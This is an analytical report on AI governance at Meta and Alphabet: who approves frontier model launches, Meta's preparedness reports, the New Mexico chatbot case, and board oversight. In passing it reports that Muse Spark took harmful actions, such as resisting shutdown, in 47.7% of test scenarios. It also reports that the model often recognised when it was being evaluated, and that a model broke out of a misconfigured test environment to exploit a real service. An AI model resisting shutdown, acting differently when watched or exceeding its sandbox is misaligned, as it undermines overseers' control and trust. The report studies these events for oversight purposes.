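He also runs model development. The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026) describes him as the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models. The evaluators work there too. Meta credits its preparedness reports to the lab's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and to an AI security team. The same executive therefore sets the lab's goals, supervises the people who test its models and approves the launch.

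The lab is young. In 2025 Zuckerberg put about $14 billion into Wang's data-labelling company, Scale AI, and brought Wang to Meta. The two men said on a podcast, as Witman reported, that a 44-minute phone call and a memo helped persuade Zuckerberg. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of its latest models, dates the "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work to fourteen months earlier, about August 2025.

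The organisation has kept changing since. By June 2026 Meta had appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song vice-president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Version 2 of the framework gives her post no role. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that product-focused AI development was continuing alongside Wang's longer-term research, which may have been a way for Zuckerberg to hedge his bets. If a group outside Wang's lab built a frontier model, Wang would be a more independent judge of it than he is of Muse.

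Version 2 does not specify whom the chief AI officer reports to. Zuckerberg recruited Wang and presumably supervises him. The framework gives the chief executive no part in decisions about a model, but Zuckerberg could still overrule Wang through his ordinary management authority, as Pichai could overrule Kavukcuoglu at Google.

Neither version 2 nor the preparedness reports name the director. Summer Yue was the contact for the first report, which makes her a plausible candidate, but companies choose contacts for many reasons. By July the only contact was Nathaniel Li, which could reflect a change in the post or just a change in who handled the email. The post is supposed to make someone accountable, so it is a poor result that the director is unknown even though the director's supervisor is documented. Meta could fix this with one line naming the director in the next report.

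### The preparedness reports

In version 2, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, describing the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment".

The first was Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. One passage in Version 2 refers to a report "published alongside" a model's release, while another only requires it "in a timely manner". A 20-day gap could count as timely, but not as publication alongside the release.

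#### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

Meta applied the framework to Muse Spark straight away. Without safeguards, the model reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

In its governance section, Meta calls the chief AI officer and the director the "key decision-makers" for the risk levels. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. The process ended with agreement on where Meta would deploy the model, a check that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, and sign-off on the risk levels.

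This is more than Google disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon, and it confirms that the two officers did at least part of the job that version 2 gives them. But the report only partly keeps Meta's promise, since it describes a process but leaves out the decision. Meta doesn't identify who approved the launch. In the report's summary, Meta writes "We therefore release Muse Spark", where "we" could be either officer, both, or someone above them. Readers also can't tell whether the officers ever disagreed or whether anyone sent the model back for more work.

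Meta also gave Muse Spark to a small percentage of users before the launch. On a service with a billion users, 1% would be 10 million people. Version 2 allows such trials after a preliminary assessment but does not specify who approves them. Meta had promised to document findings from these early deployments in the report. In the Muse Spark report, it described the safeguards used in the trial and committed to reporting incidents and monitoring results for future models.

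#### A narrow pass

Another problem is that the same two officers confirm the rules for test scores and apply them. Version 2 gives examples of results Meta will accept, such as a model refusing or answering safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 98% with its safeguards in place.

Muse Spark did much worse on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions when tempted to, for instance to avoid being shut down. It scored 47.7%, just under Meta's example limit of 50%. Two of the three rival models in the comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored zero.

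Meta published the limit one day before the launch, when its staff may well have known roughly how Muse Spark would score. This doesn't show that anyone chose the number to let the model through. Meta calls the limit illustrative, and it applies only to models that have passed certain tests of ability. Muse Spark also had less freedom to act inside Meta's chat assistant than in the test, and its successor scored 1.1% in July. Still, nobody outside the lab had to approve the limit, and Muse Spark would have failed a stricter one, such as 40%.

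The officers also depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark was aware of being tested more often than any other model it had seen. Meta's staff then checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour and found effects in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. In STPA's terms, the accuracy of the officers' process model depends on the accuracy of this feedback. Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding.

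#### Less about governance in each report

Meta's later reports contain less about who decides. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) mentions the officers only as examples of key decision-makers who provided oversight. The governance section of the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) is a single paragraph and mentions no officer or committee.

Muse Spark 1.1 was arguably the riskier release. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, it was high-risk for cyber attacks as well as for chemical and biological weapons. Meta also offered it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The governance section may be short just because Meta didn't want to repeat the first report, since it refers readers back to that report on other subjects. But it doesn't do so for governance, so readers can't be sure that the same people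 made the decision in the same way.

Meta also released its next generation, Muse Wonder, before publishing all the evidence for its risk assessment. The model launched on 12 October with a model card, and Meta promised that a fuller report would be "available soon", according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). The card did include Meta's main conclusion, which was that it couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards but rated the risk that remained with them as moderate or lower.

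Meta also has to update a report if events, such as a "major incident", change its assessment of the risk. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists a possible case from August 2026. During a cybersecurity test Meta ran with the company Irregular, one of its models reportedly got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and exploited a flaw in another company's real service. Version 2 makes the director responsible for the reports, so the director would presumably decide whether this incident was major enough to require an update. An outside auditor would want to know that decision and the reasons for it.

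### Should one executive both build and approve?

There is a good argument for Meta's arrangement. Wang can order changes that a safety officer with no control over development could only request, such as a slower training schedule or more chips for testing. He can immediately move engineers from a new feature to a broken safeguard, and he doesn't need another executive's consent to stop a training run. He also can't claim that someone else was responsible for safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to name an individual who can say no, and for launches Meta comes closer to this than Google does.

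Separating the two duties could also make developers careless. If an independent office checks every model, they may start to treat safety as a matter of passing its review. A development chief who must sign the risk assessment has a reason to think about risk from the start.

Wang has to judge his own work after Meta's finance chief has repeatedly reminded him that it must succeed. If a new model were a month late and the director believed its biology safeguards were too weak, Wang would have to weigh uncertain evidence of a rare disaster against the certainty of another delay. He would hear that evidence from someone whose budget and career he controls. He could be sincere and still find the reassuring interpretation more convincing. A director who expected to lose the argument might also soften the warning.

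Meta's move away from open weights makes a mistaken approval easier to correct. Anyone could download its earlier Llama models, but Muse Spark is closed, as *Life After Llama* describes. If Wang approves a closed model too early, Meta can still withdraw it or add safeguards, which it could not do once people had downloaded an open model. Version 2 still allows open releases, under the same two officers, but staff must then test against attackers who retrain the model.

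The objection to Wang's double role seems stronger than the defence, because most of the benefits come from his power over development and would remain if he no longer made the final decision on risk. He and the director could both keep the power to stop a model at any time. If the director refused to approve a launch, the refusal would stand until someone above Wang overruled it in writing, and Meta would disclose the overruling in the preparedness report. That person would probably be Zuckerberg, who has commercial reasons of his own to side with Wang. But he would have to read the director's objection first, and his decision would leave a record.

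## Who set Meta's chatbot rules for minors

Outsiders can only infer that Mark Zuckerberg could overrule the officers named in Meta's frontier framework. A dispute over chatbots and children provides more direct evidence of how he uses his authority. In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and talk with users as a friend or romantic partner. Some of its safety staff had asked for tighter limits. In January 2026, a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico made public their objections and colleagues' accounts of what Zuckerberg decided.

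The harm at issue was sexual and romantic conversation involving minors, which is very different from a biological attack. But the case shows both a decision about an AI product at Meta and the internal arguments against it, which outsiders rarely get to see together.

### The Content Risk Standards

The staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots worked from an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters described the rulebook in an August 2025 article, which Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

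One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also praise a child's looks, and one example of an acceptable reply was a gushing compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Elsewhere they let Meta AI argue that one race is less intelligent than another, or make false claims about a public figure if it added a disclaimer. Acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules marked the outer limit of what a chatbot could do.

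Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the new version.

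US Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company that such an error was inexplicable. It would have had to get past three departments and the chief ethicist. Quite plausibly, nobody read all 200 pages closely. Or the approvers may have read the passages and found them acceptable until a journalist asked about them. The list of approvers doesn't show which explanation is right, who proposed the rule, or whether any one department could have removed it.

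Reuters did not list Zuckerberg among the approvers, but *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites another Reuters report that he told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring". Meta did not comment on his part in the rules.

### What Zuckerberg reportedly decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won access to chatbot records on 7 November 2025, although Meta had called it "entirely infeasible" to provide them so close to trial. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes in detail the internal emails and messages quoted in a court filing that became public on 26 January 2026.

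In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults under-18 AI characters for romance was neither "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. In February an employee, whose name the filing redacts, reported that Zuckerberg thought Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted to stress choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

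In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots for users under 18. One recalled having "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The leaders of GenAI, Meta's generative AI group, had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

| Question | Safety staff and their allies | Zuckerberg, as colleagues described him |
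|---|---|---|
| May adults have romantic characters under 18? | No | No |
| May chatbots have explicit conversations with teenagers? | Some objected to sexual companions altogether | Not with younger teenagers, at least |
| May parents turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No |
| How freely may chatbots discuss sex with adults? | Under a proposal whose terms are not public | More freely than under that proposal |

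In the filing, the attorney general alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails, which goes further than what these messages show. The allegation fits the dispute over parental controls well but fits the first row of the table poorly, where Zuckerberg reportedly wanted the same limit as Sinha and Davis.

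Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even these "clearly show Mark Zuckerberg giving the direction" to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. This is a reasonable defence of Zuckerberg's judgement, but in making it Stone concedes that Zuckerberg had the authority to give that direction. New Mexico and Meta both describe Zuckerberg as the person who set the limits, though they disagree about how strict those limits were.

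Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited. The message about parental controls is especially indirect evidence because an employee was repeating what GenAI's leaders had attributed to him. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument, and GenAI's leaders may have presented a general preference for fewer restrictions as a specific decision. The meeting summary is better evidence because someone presumably wrote it to record what Zuckerberg wanted, although that person could have misunderstood him.

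### What the trial established

The case went to trial in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. On 6 August he ruled for the state in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. The much larger penalty reported in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) concerns Facebook privacy.

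Chatbots take up a small part of the 68-page judgment. Biedscheid found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Meta spent much of the trial on how teenagers evade its safety tools but, in Biedscheid's words, "expressed exasperated surprise" that they also misused its chatbots. He was unimpressed and concluded that Meta should have expected the misuse. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, had warned in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

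Meta must now prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate such interactions with a minor. The order lasts five years by default, and an appeal would pause that period if Meta posted a bond.

Biedscheid made no finding about who set the chatbot rules. He didn't need to, because Meta was the defendant and was liable whether the decision came from Zuckerberg, a product manager or a committee. The trial therefore didn't settle the allegation that Zuckerberg overruled safety staff.

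Fortune (2026) reported that the state also wanted a Child Safety Monitor, paid for by Meta, with the authority to investigate internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish its findings. The monitor might have made later decisions easier to trace. If managers didn't act on an employee's warning, the employee could have taken it to someone outside Meta's chain of command. Biedscheid refused the request because the state had been vague about what the monitor would check and by what standard. Instead, Meta must file a report with the court every six months, which should show whether it is following the order but need not include who inside the company objected to what.

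### Meta's risk review of new launches

Besides Sinha and Davis, another possible check on the companions was Meta's company-wide process for reviewing the risks of new products and features. Part of that process goes back to a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Ha, 2025, *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*).

The FTC made the duty much more specific in a 2019 order that came with a $5 billion penalty. The order required Facebook, as Meta was then called, to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. It also provided that only an independent committee of the board, not Zuckerberg, can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. Meta's frontier framework gives its director of alignment and risk no such protection.

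But the 2019 order concerns privacy, and a chatbot can flirt with a child without misusing any data. Meta used what it called integrity reviews to assess harm to minors and the spread of toxic content. Nobody has reported what the privacy or integrity reviews concluded about the AI companions, or whether a reviewer tried to block them.

Meta has since changed the process. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, said the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had done almost all of the reviews, and a product team needed the risk assessors' approval before it could launch. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire, gets an "instant decision" with a list of risks and requirements, and then checks for itself that it has met the requirements. It can ask for a human review,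 but that is no longer the default. The documents indicated that Meta was considering automating even its reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that products in the European Union would go through a separate process. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work but needed human checks. Another former employee thought faster reviews were almost self-defeating, given how much scrutiny Meta's launches attract. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs in those teams in October 2025. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance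 officer for products, said the cuts resulted from the move away from manual reviews.

Automating the easy cases makes sense if Meta can tell which cases are easy, but that judgment relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. A team that sees romantic companions as a small addition to an existing chat feature may answer every question honestly and still get a quick approval. In STPA's terms, the reviewer's process model comes mostly from the people the reviewer is supposed to control.

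The advocacy group EPIC has linked automation to the chatbot rules and argues that AI cannot make up for Meta's flawed policies. This is a fair warning about future products, since an automated reviewer applying the old Content Risk Standards would have accepted romantic chats with children. But automation doesn't explain the decisions of early 2024, which came more than a year before NPR's report. Experienced people had already identified the danger and objected in writing.

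### The chain from safety staff to Zuckerberg

The rulebook, the messages and the accounts of the risk review give the following chain for the companions.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff could object to a planned feature | Emails from Sinha and Davis, quoted in the state's filing | Reported |
| GenAI's leaders could refuse a control that safety staff wanted | An employee's message, quoted in the filing | Reported |
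| Zuckerberg set the limits on the companions | Colleagues' messages and a meeting summary, with Stone's statement that he gave "the direction" | Reported |
| Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the written rules | The rulebook, which Meta confirmed was genuine | Documented |
| Zuckerberg knew of the rule on romantic chats with children | No public evidence | Unknown |
| The company-wide risk review could have stopped the companions | The process existed, but its part in this launch is not public | Unknown |

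The conclusion that safety staff advised and Zuckerberg decided is therefore graded "reported", but it is strong for that grade because Meta's own defence relies on it. Zuckerberg's testimony about an older decision also supports it. He had lifted Instagram's temporary ban on cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. In a deposition that jurors watched in March, he explained that he had not considered the examples people gave him "clear evidence" of harm, according to Fortune (2026).

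The link between Zuckerberg and the rulebook is much weaker. He reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and be less restrictive elsewhere. Staff who took that literally might have written a rule that allowed romance but not explicit sex. Nothing public shows that they wrote it for this reason, and nobody has attributed anything like the example about the eight-year-old to him.

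His restrictions may not have been fully effective either. Colleagues reported in February 2024 that he didn't want adults to have romantic characters under 18, but in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots. Either staff never built working safeguards to carry out his instruction, or the safeguards failed.

Zuckerberg evidently knew that staff had proposed stricter limits, since he wanted to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to the meeting summary. The leaders who approved Google's Bard, by contrast, may have seen only an edited risk assessment. If Zuckerberg understood the objections and disagreed with them, better reporting lines would not have helped much.

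### What court records reveal and leave out

A company's policies, which it writes partly for regulators and the public, show who is supposed to decide, but employees' messages show whom they actually had to persuade. An outsider with only the Content Risk Standards would have concluded that three departments and an ethicist controlled the chatbot rules, but the messages point to someone else. Meta would probably not have published the messages voluntarily, so the court's power to compel disclosure matters. Employees wrote them in early 2024, before anyone knew how the public would react, so hindsight did not affect what they wrote.

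But a litigant chooses which messages to quote. Suppose safety staff at a company raised 50 objections in a year and won 45 of them. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the other five, and a reader of the filing might think that nobody listened to the safety staff. One well-documented case can show that a chief executive is able to overrule them, but it is almost no evidence of how often he does. Meta could correct a misleading selection by releasing the rest of the correspondence, although it would also have reasons to be selective.

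Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure can mislead without the context that the product was unreleased, as the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) notes. If Meta held the product back because of those results, the tests served their purpose and safety staff may have won.

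The filing's lack of messages from Zuckerberg is also hard to interpret. He may have had little to do with the details, or he may have preferred meetings and calls, which leave only other people's notes. Chatbot records became part of the case a few months before trial, so the state may also have missed documents a longer search would have found.

### What carries over to frontier models

The GenAI group that cited Zuckerberg's decision in 2024 also built Meta's Llama models, so the same executives handled companion chatbots and frontier models. Alexandr Wang's lab has since taken over that work, but it is still under Zuckerberg. If he decides whether parents can switch off a chatbot, he would probably also get involved in a dispute over delaying a flagship model that costs billions of dollars.

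His demand for clear evidence of harm would also matter more for a frontier model. Instagram can lift a ban on filters, watch what happens and restore the ban if necessary. But testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons will rarely produce clear evidence of harm before someone misuses the model, so an executive who applied the same standard would approve nearly every release.

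The case is much weaker evidence of who can halt AI development, because nobody is known to have asked Meta to stop training a model. The staff wanted changes to a product, and Meta could make those changes at any time. In January 2026, nearly two years after the first objections, it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready.

Overruling staff would also be harder today under the frontier framework. In 2024 Zuckerberg could reject parental controls without breaking any published rule. Now a high-risk rating from Wang and the director of alignment and risk would require Meta to add safeguards before release, and SB 53 gives that rule legal force. Zuckerberg could still press the two officers to change the rating, and they would have to decide whether to approve the new one.

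## What the boards of Alphabet and Meta oversee

Pichai and Zuckerberg each answer to a board of directors. Alphabet and Meta are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives the board authority over a corporation's business. A majority of directors could therefore order the chief executive to hold back a model or stop training it, and could dismiss him if he refused. Whether they would depends largely on who elects them and what they hear about the models.

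### How the founders control the vote

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten. Alphabet also sells Class C shares, which have no votes.

Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 52.7% of its votes on 6 April 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Page held 27.4% and Brin 25.3%. Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owned roughly 13% of its shares, as investors noted in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

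Page and Brin together have a majority of Alphabet's votes, while Pichai has less than 1%, so they could replace the directors and, through them, Pichai. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about halting a model, the other shareholders' votes would decide which of them prevailed. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairs the board. He also has a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who supervise him.

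Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent under stock exchange rules. Their lead director, Robert Kimmitt, can call a board meeting without Zuckerberg's consent. But other shareholders can't keep a director Zuckerberg opposes or remove one he supports. In May 2026, they withheld about 55% of their votes from John Elkann, who had attended little more than 70% of his meetings the year before, but he was still re-elected with 83% of the total vote.

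That estimate comes from subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The same method shows how a popular shareholder proposal to end Meta's dual-class structure failed at that meeting. Zuckerberg had about 3,419 million votes, nearly all of them from 341.8 million Class B shares.

| Votes, in millions | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
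| Zuckerberg (estimated) | 0 | 3,419 | 0 |
| Everyone else (estimated) | 1,313 | 229 | 8 |
| Official total | 1,313 | 3,648 | 8 |

About 85% of the outside votes supported the proposal, but its official support was 26%. Meta doesn't publish votes by shareholder or by class, so the first two rows rest on the assumption that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it. This is fairly safe because everyone else cast only 1,550 million votes, so most of the 3,648 million votes against must have been his. The proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had voted for it.

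Another proposal would have had Meta publish vote results by share class, making this guesswork unnecessary. Its supporters argued, in a document on the website of the investor coalition ICCR (2026), that Meta hadn't identified any material burden in doing so. The proposal also failed, although about 64% of outside votes supported it.

### Which board committee covers AI

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, whose powers they set out in written charters. Alphabet and Meta both reorganised their committees in 2025 and summarise the current charters in their proxy statements.

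| Committee | Members | Meetings in 2025 | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Risk and Compliance | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | 1, after its creation in October | "Principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" |
| Meta, Audit & Privacy | Nancy Killefer (chair), Peggy Alford, John Arnold | 5, after its creation in June | Product compliance, including for "generative AI" |
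| Meta, Risk & Strategy | Charles Songhurst (chair), Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Dana White | 2, after its creation in June | Strategic priorities, and how growth plans balance against risk |

None of these summaries describes a committee as having the power to approve, delay or refuse a model's release, or to halt its training. The committees review, discuss and recommend. The full board keeps the power to order a stop as part of its general authority over the company, but neither proxy statement describes the board using that power on a model.

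Meta assigns oversight of AI more clearly than Alphabet does, because it mentions generative AI in a committee's duties. But the duty is "product compliance", which is narrower than safety. If a new Muse model broke no law but Meta's tests suggested it could help someone make a pathogen, the Audit & Privacy Committee would have to treat the risk as a compliance matter to take it up, perhaps because Meta must follow its own published framework. Otherwise the risk would fall to the Risk & Strategy Committee, whose listed duties mention technology and product development but not AI. Meta's directors also told shareholders, in a passage about strategy, talent and infrastructure, that they had overseen "the development of frontier models".

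AI isn't among the listed duties of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee. The board says elsewhere in the proxy statement that the committee covers its assigned risks "including those related to AI, as needed", but doesn't say who decides when the need arises. If managers decide, the committee will mostly hear about problems that managers already consider serious.

The committee can investigate matters that come to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, so its three members could question a Gemini model's testers without going through Pichai or Kavukcuoglu. In STPA's terms, they can open their own feedback channel, but only once they suspect that something is wrong. The same three people make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025, so their time is limited.

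Alphabet argues that its directors' technical and scientific expertise makes further rules unnecessary. Some directors are qualified. Frances Arnold, a biochemical engineer at Caltech, could probably follow an argument about whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. But she sits on the governance committee, not the risk committee, which consists of two investment executives and Salesforce's chief operating and financial officer. Arnold can attend the risk committee's meetings, which are open to all directors.

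Meta's privacy programme shows that a board committee can have firmer powers. Under the Federal Trade Commission's order, the Audit & Privacy Committee oversees the selection and performance of the employees who run that programme, and the choice of an outside assessor. Meta describes no similar role for the committee in frontier safety.

### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council brings some Alphabet directors together with senior Google managers. According to Google's February progress report, the council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and managers on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, sharing the benefits of AGI widely, scientific "moonshots", and national and international standards.

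Google hasn't named the council's members or published how often it meets, what it has recommended or whether anyone followed the advice. Hassabis is a plausible member, given his new role advising Pichai on AGI, but that is a guess. Page and Brin, as directors, would also be eligible. If either belonged, his informal remarks at a meeting might have more influence than a formal vote of the risk committee.

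The council isn't one of the five standing committees in Alphabet's proxy statement. Delaware boards can delegate their own powers only to committees of directors, and the council includes managers, so it could advise the board to stop a model but couldn't issue that order in the board's name. Managers on the council could still use the authority they have in their regular jobs, and directors could take its advice to the full board.

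The council is documented as an advisory body, but its membership and meetings are unknown. It probably gives some directors a better picture of AGI than quarterly business reviews would. But the Launch Review forum approves launches, and nothing public suggests that the council sees a model's test results before release.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders had put AI proposals on both companies' ballots by 2024, and none has passed. At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, all thirteen shareholder proposals failed, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. One of them, on how the company oversees the data it uses for AI, got 12.3% of the vote. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* (2025) lists proposals on AI data and deepfakes on Meta's ballot that year.

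In 2026 SHARE, a Canadian investor group acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asked directly for board oversight of AI by proposing that Alphabet add the subject to its Audit Committee's charter. The table shows this proposal alongside the other main AI proposals of that year.

| Company | Proposal | For, in millions | Against, in millions | Official support | Estimated outside support |
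|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Put AI oversight in a committee charter | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Assess AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 23.4% to 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI data use | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 30.9% to 37.6% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data use | 504 | 4,447 | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Meta | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 6.6% | 21.1% |

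The higher Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which removes all Class B votes on the assumption that their holders sided with the board. The lower ones remove only Page's and Brin's votes. The Meta estimates remove only Zuckerberg's votes, as corpgov does in *Meta AGM Results*. The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. Outside support for equal voting rights at Alphabet was about 96% with all Class B votes removed and 79% with only Page's and Brin's removed.

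All of the AI proposals would have failed even under one share, one vote, so the founders' extra votes don't explain the result. The proposal on board oversight would have lost by about nine to one. Investors may have thought Alphabet's new risk committee was enough, or that changing a charter would achieve little.

SHARE argued that Alphabet left a gap in October 2025 when it removed civil and human rights from the charters of its audit and risk committees. The company had added them in 2020, and it removed them while its spending on AI was rising steeply. SHARE also pointed to Microsoft, Cisco and other companies that have assigned AI risk to a board committee. Alphabet's directors replied that the whole board regularly discusses AI strategy and is responsible for AI risks, including those to human rights. They wanted to keep the committees' duties broad so that the committees could be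 "nimble and flexible".

This reply has some merit, since a board whose ten directors all follow AI may understand it better than one that leaves it to three. But when the whole board is responsible for AI, no particular director has to ask for the test results, and a discussion of AI strategy can easily leave those results out.

Meta's directors gave similar answers to the proposals on data and chatbots. They cited the company's existing risk reviews and privacy programme, and the work of the Audit & Privacy Committee. None of Meta's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 concerned catastrophic risk or the approval of frontier models.

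Even a majority vote for SHARE's proposal might have changed little. The proposal only requested a new charter, so the directors could have declined. The new charter would have required the Audit Committee to review AI policies and report on them to the full board, but would not have given it authority over a release.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors also have a legal reason to find out about dangers inside their company. The Caremark case, decided in Delaware in 1996, involved a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Under later decisions, shareholders who sue must show that the directors made no such effort, or set up a system and then consciously ignored it. Poor judgement isn't enough, and these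 suits seldom succeed.

The shareholders got further in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule that managers must report such warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

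Model safety is less clearly mission critical for Alphabet and Meta. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so their lawyers could argue that model safety is one risk among dozens. A company that only builds models would find that argument much harder to make. But Alphabet has weakened its case by telling shareholders that AI is "fundamental to our core operations".

Courts also apply the duty more readily when a company breaks the law than when it takes business risks. Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignores its published safety framework may now be breaking the law, so directors at both companies would be wise to have a regular way of learning whether staff followed the framework. This is an inference from the older cases, and a court could disagree.

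The duty helps information reach the board, but it does much less to determine who can refuse a release, and it still wouldn't make a board stop anything. Suppose Alphabet's directors learn that a new model's biology safeguards are weak, discuss the evidence for an hour and let the launch go ahead. They may have made a terrible decision, but the reporting system worked, so a Caremark claim would probably fail.

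A founder can use his votes to defeat a shareholder proposal, but not a lawsuit. A person with a few shares can sue on the company's behalf, and can first ask for board minutes to see what the directors were told. Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg, settled a suit of this kind over user privacy in July 2025.

### Alphabet's settlement and its new committee

Alphabet also settled a shareholder suit in 2025 that accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. According to news reports at the time, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. These terms are graded "reported".

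Documents show that the board created a committee with that name in October 2025. The committee's link to the suit is a strong inference. In his letter to shareholders, Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, attributed the committee to the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and didn't mention the suit.

SHARE cited a recent settlement between Alphabet and its shareholders, presumably this one, as a warning about weak AI governance, which is a stretch because the case was about competition law. The board has confirmed that the new committee's remit includes AI, but only "as needed". If the committee grew out of an antitrust suit, its first priority is likely to be antitrust and other regulation, which could leave it less time for model safety.

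### What securities filings leave out

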